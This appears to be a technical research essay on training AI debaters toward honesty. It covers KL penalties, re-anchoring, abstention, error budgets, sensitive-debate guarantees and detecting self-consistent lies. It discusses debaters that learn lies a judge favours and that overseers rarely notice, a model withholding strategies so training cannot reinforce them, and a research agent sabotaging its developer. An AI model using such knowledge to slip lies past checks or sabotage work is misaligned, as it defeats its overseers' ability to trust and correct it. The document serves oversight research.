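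Re-anchoring has an advantage over lowering the temperature because it lets the policy approach the maximum reward under a strong penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that with a fixed reference policy, a model can come close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. But under a weak penalty, policy gradients can go wrong during training. In their example, the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, but training makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. Resetting the reference policy allows a strong penalty in every round, which prevents this collapse. In debate, though, the response with the maximum reward is the one the judge prefers, even if it is false.

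Existing convergence proofs for games do not quite cover a purely honest equilibrium, which gives lies no probability. Yu and colleagues prove that repeated re-anchoring leads to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but they assume that this equilibrium gives every strategy some probability. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar assumption for a method with no penalty. This gap does not matter in the two-answer game, because the odds of lying shrink by the same factor each round. In debates where the margin depends on the opponent, convergence to honesty would need a separate proof.

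Developers already reset reference policies for other reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resetting both the reference policy and the optimizer's state after a model's score on programming problems suddenly dropped. But giving up the original reference can do harm if the judge is unreliable. When Tang and colleagues ran self-play for nine rounds with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the third round produced the best model. They suspect that the small preference model acting as judge became less accurate as responses grew less like the starting model's.

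### Letting the debater abstain

A debater that can abstain has an alternative to lying when it cannot defend the truth. Suppose a proposer earns a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining, and its reference policy answers truthfully 64% of the time, answers falsely 16% of the time and abstains the other 20%. The next table shows its policy after training at a temperature of 0.1.

| Judge accepts true / false answers | True | False | Abstains | False if it must answer |
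|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 99.4% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 30% / 28% | 28% | 6% | 66% | 17% |
| 60% / 70% | 56% | 38% | 6% | 40% |

On any one question, abstaining lowers the probability of true and false answers by the same proportion, so the answers the debater still gives are no more likely to be true. The overall lie rate falls because the debater abstains most when the judge would probably reject any answer. If the judge readily accepts the lie, the debater gains little by abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.7 makes the debater abstain 34% of the time on the misjudged question, but 93% on the question where the judge is skeptical of every answer.

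### Where the residue enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. The agent works in an isolated datacentre, for example for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. A developer would have to establish four claims:

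1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above ε, a slightly higher limit.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. One major gap is that a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, and nobody knows how to rule this out.

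If the developer uses a KL penalty, ε′ must include the average residue. The developer could instead treat the regularized equilibrium as an approximate equilibrium of the original game. For example, a debater that lies 1.2% of the time when the margin is 0.3 lowers its chance of winning by less than 0.004. But if the margin were 0.01, a debater could lie 37% of the time and still lower its chance of winning by less than 0.004. The second claim therefore has to rule out large error rates among debaters that win almost as often as possible, which is difficult if many questions have small margins.

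The KL penalty also makes the judge's random errors more important. Buhl and colleagues expect such errors to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. This is reasonable without a penalty, when only the sign of the margin matters. But random errors shrink the margin, and under a penalty a smaller margin leaves more lies. If a judge reverses its verdict at random in 20% of debates, a margin of 0.3 becomes 0.18. At a temperature of 0.1, this raises the residue from 1.2% to 4%.

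### Low-stakes deployment and an error budget

The fourth claim depends on what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a little damage. Let D be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between training updates and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of D · k · √T. An error rate of ε′ that training cannot remove adds a term of order D · ε′ · T, which is linear in T and so eventually exceeds the first. If k is 10, ε′ is 1% and the constants in the two terms are equal, this happens after about a million decisions.

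The next table gives an error budget for a million answers. The temperature is 0.05, and the reference policy lies 20% of the time. The judge clearly favors the truth on 90% of the questions, barely favors it on 9% and favors the lie on 1%.

| Answers | Margin | False, one sample | False, majority of five | False, one sample after re-anchoring once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 0.3 | 560 | 0 | 1 |
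| 90,000 | 0.02 | 12,920 | 2,120 | 9,090 |
| 10,000 | −0.1 | 6,490 | 7,630 | 9,320 |
| **Total** | | **about 20,000 (2.0%)** | **about 9,750 (1.0%)** | **about 18,400 (1.8%)** |

Voting halves the total, but the share of lies on the misjudged questions rises from a third to more than three quarters. These are also the lies overseers are least likely to notice. If a developer could check only answers from the first two groups, the measured error rate with voting would be 0.2%, about a fifth of the true rate.

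The way lies cluster matters as much as their number. Suppose the agent gives these answers in 1,000 runs of 1,000 answers each, and sabotaging a run takes 50 false answers. If the 9,750 lies are scattered at random, each run contains about ten, and the chance that any run reaches 50 is negligible. But if the misjudged questions all concern one subject and fill ten runs, each of those runs contains about 760 lies, even though the average error rate is the same.

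Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every remaining error does as much harm as a capable adversary could make it do. The developer must then show that the agent cannot make enough errors in one run to cause serious harm. Resetting the datacentre after each run is meant to stop errors from accumulating across runs. A checking model also debates the finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each check is independent and wrongly approves a bad paper 14% of the time, about one bad paper in 19,000 passes five checks. If the error rate is 93%, 70% of bad papers pass all five. Buhl and colleagues suggest that human errors may be rarer when the consequences are more serious, which would make the remaining lies less dangerous.

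### A guarantee for each claim

An average error rate can hide a question on which the system always lies, so a guarantee for each claim would be more useful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, provides one for some kinds of argument. One debater, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit s, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges whether the last subclaim is true.

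If the original claim is false, some subclaims must be labeled wrongly, and Bob has at least a 1/s chance of picking one in each round, even if he doesn't know which ones are wrong. A single run therefore catches any false claim with probability at least 1/sᵈ, however Alice argues. An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument always wins, so one loss is enough to reject the claim.

With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three rounds, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Catching it 99% of the time can take 293 runs, each with one human judgment. Checking everything would instead take 970,299 judgments if Alice gave 99 subclaims at each step.

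The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it uses people only as a source of verdicts. When every step has a sensitivity of at least s and the final questions are all different, a protocol that is wrong with probability at most e needs at least (1 − 2e) · sᵈ judgments, which is 63 in this example. Checking a million answers to this standard would take at least 63 million human judgments, and this protocol could need 293 million. A developer would have to limit such checks to the most important claims or rely on a model that imitates human judges.

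Repeated runs could also strengthen the incentive to be honest during training. If Bob follows the protocol exactly, a single run guarantees a margin of only about 0.016, which reduces the odds of lying by 14% at a temperature of 0.1. If Alice earns her reward only by winning all 293 runs, the margin rises to 0.99. With a reference policy that lies 20% of the time, the remaining probability of lying is about one in 80,000.

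The guarantee assumes that human judgments are correct. If people believe a false subclaim at the end of the debate, a false conclusion that depends on it can remain after any number of runs.

### What repeated samples can reveal

Sampling the same question repeatedly can reveal random lies without anyone knowing the answer. If a debater lies 14% of the time, eight samples will all be true 30% of the time and will almost never all be lies. Otherwise the samples disagree, which shows that something is wrong. But a debater that lies 93% of the time on a misjudged question gives the same lie eight times in a row 56% of the time, and the agreement makes the lie look reliable.

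Ordinary language models also repeat their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A common method for detecting errors measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. It ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time for inconsistent errors, but only 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent ones, which is about chance or worse.

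Looking for counterevidence works somewhat better. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers at a time. Of the votes that were unanimous from the start, 13.4% were wrong on exam questions from the MedQA benchmark, and 79.0% were wrong on a set of expert-level questions. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. It abandoned only 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, along with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

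Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and used the result to decide when the system should abstain. They used labeled questions to set a cutoff that keeps the error rate among answered questions below a limit, with a chosen level of confidence. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only if the labeled questions come from the same distribution as those the system will face, and in debate nobody can label the questions that matter most.

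A second model can expose errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. More accurate models may be less independent, since the most accurate judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, even when they came from different companies.

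Debate training would make this problem worse if both models learned from the same judge, because the judge would push them toward the same lies. The original reference model is a better comparison, since the judge has had no influence on it. In the error budget, the re-anchored debater lies 93% of the time on the misjudged questions, while the reference model gives the truth 80% of the time. A reversal like this can mean that training introduced an error or corrected one, so people would still have to investigate. The comparison would also miss any lie that the reference model already favored.
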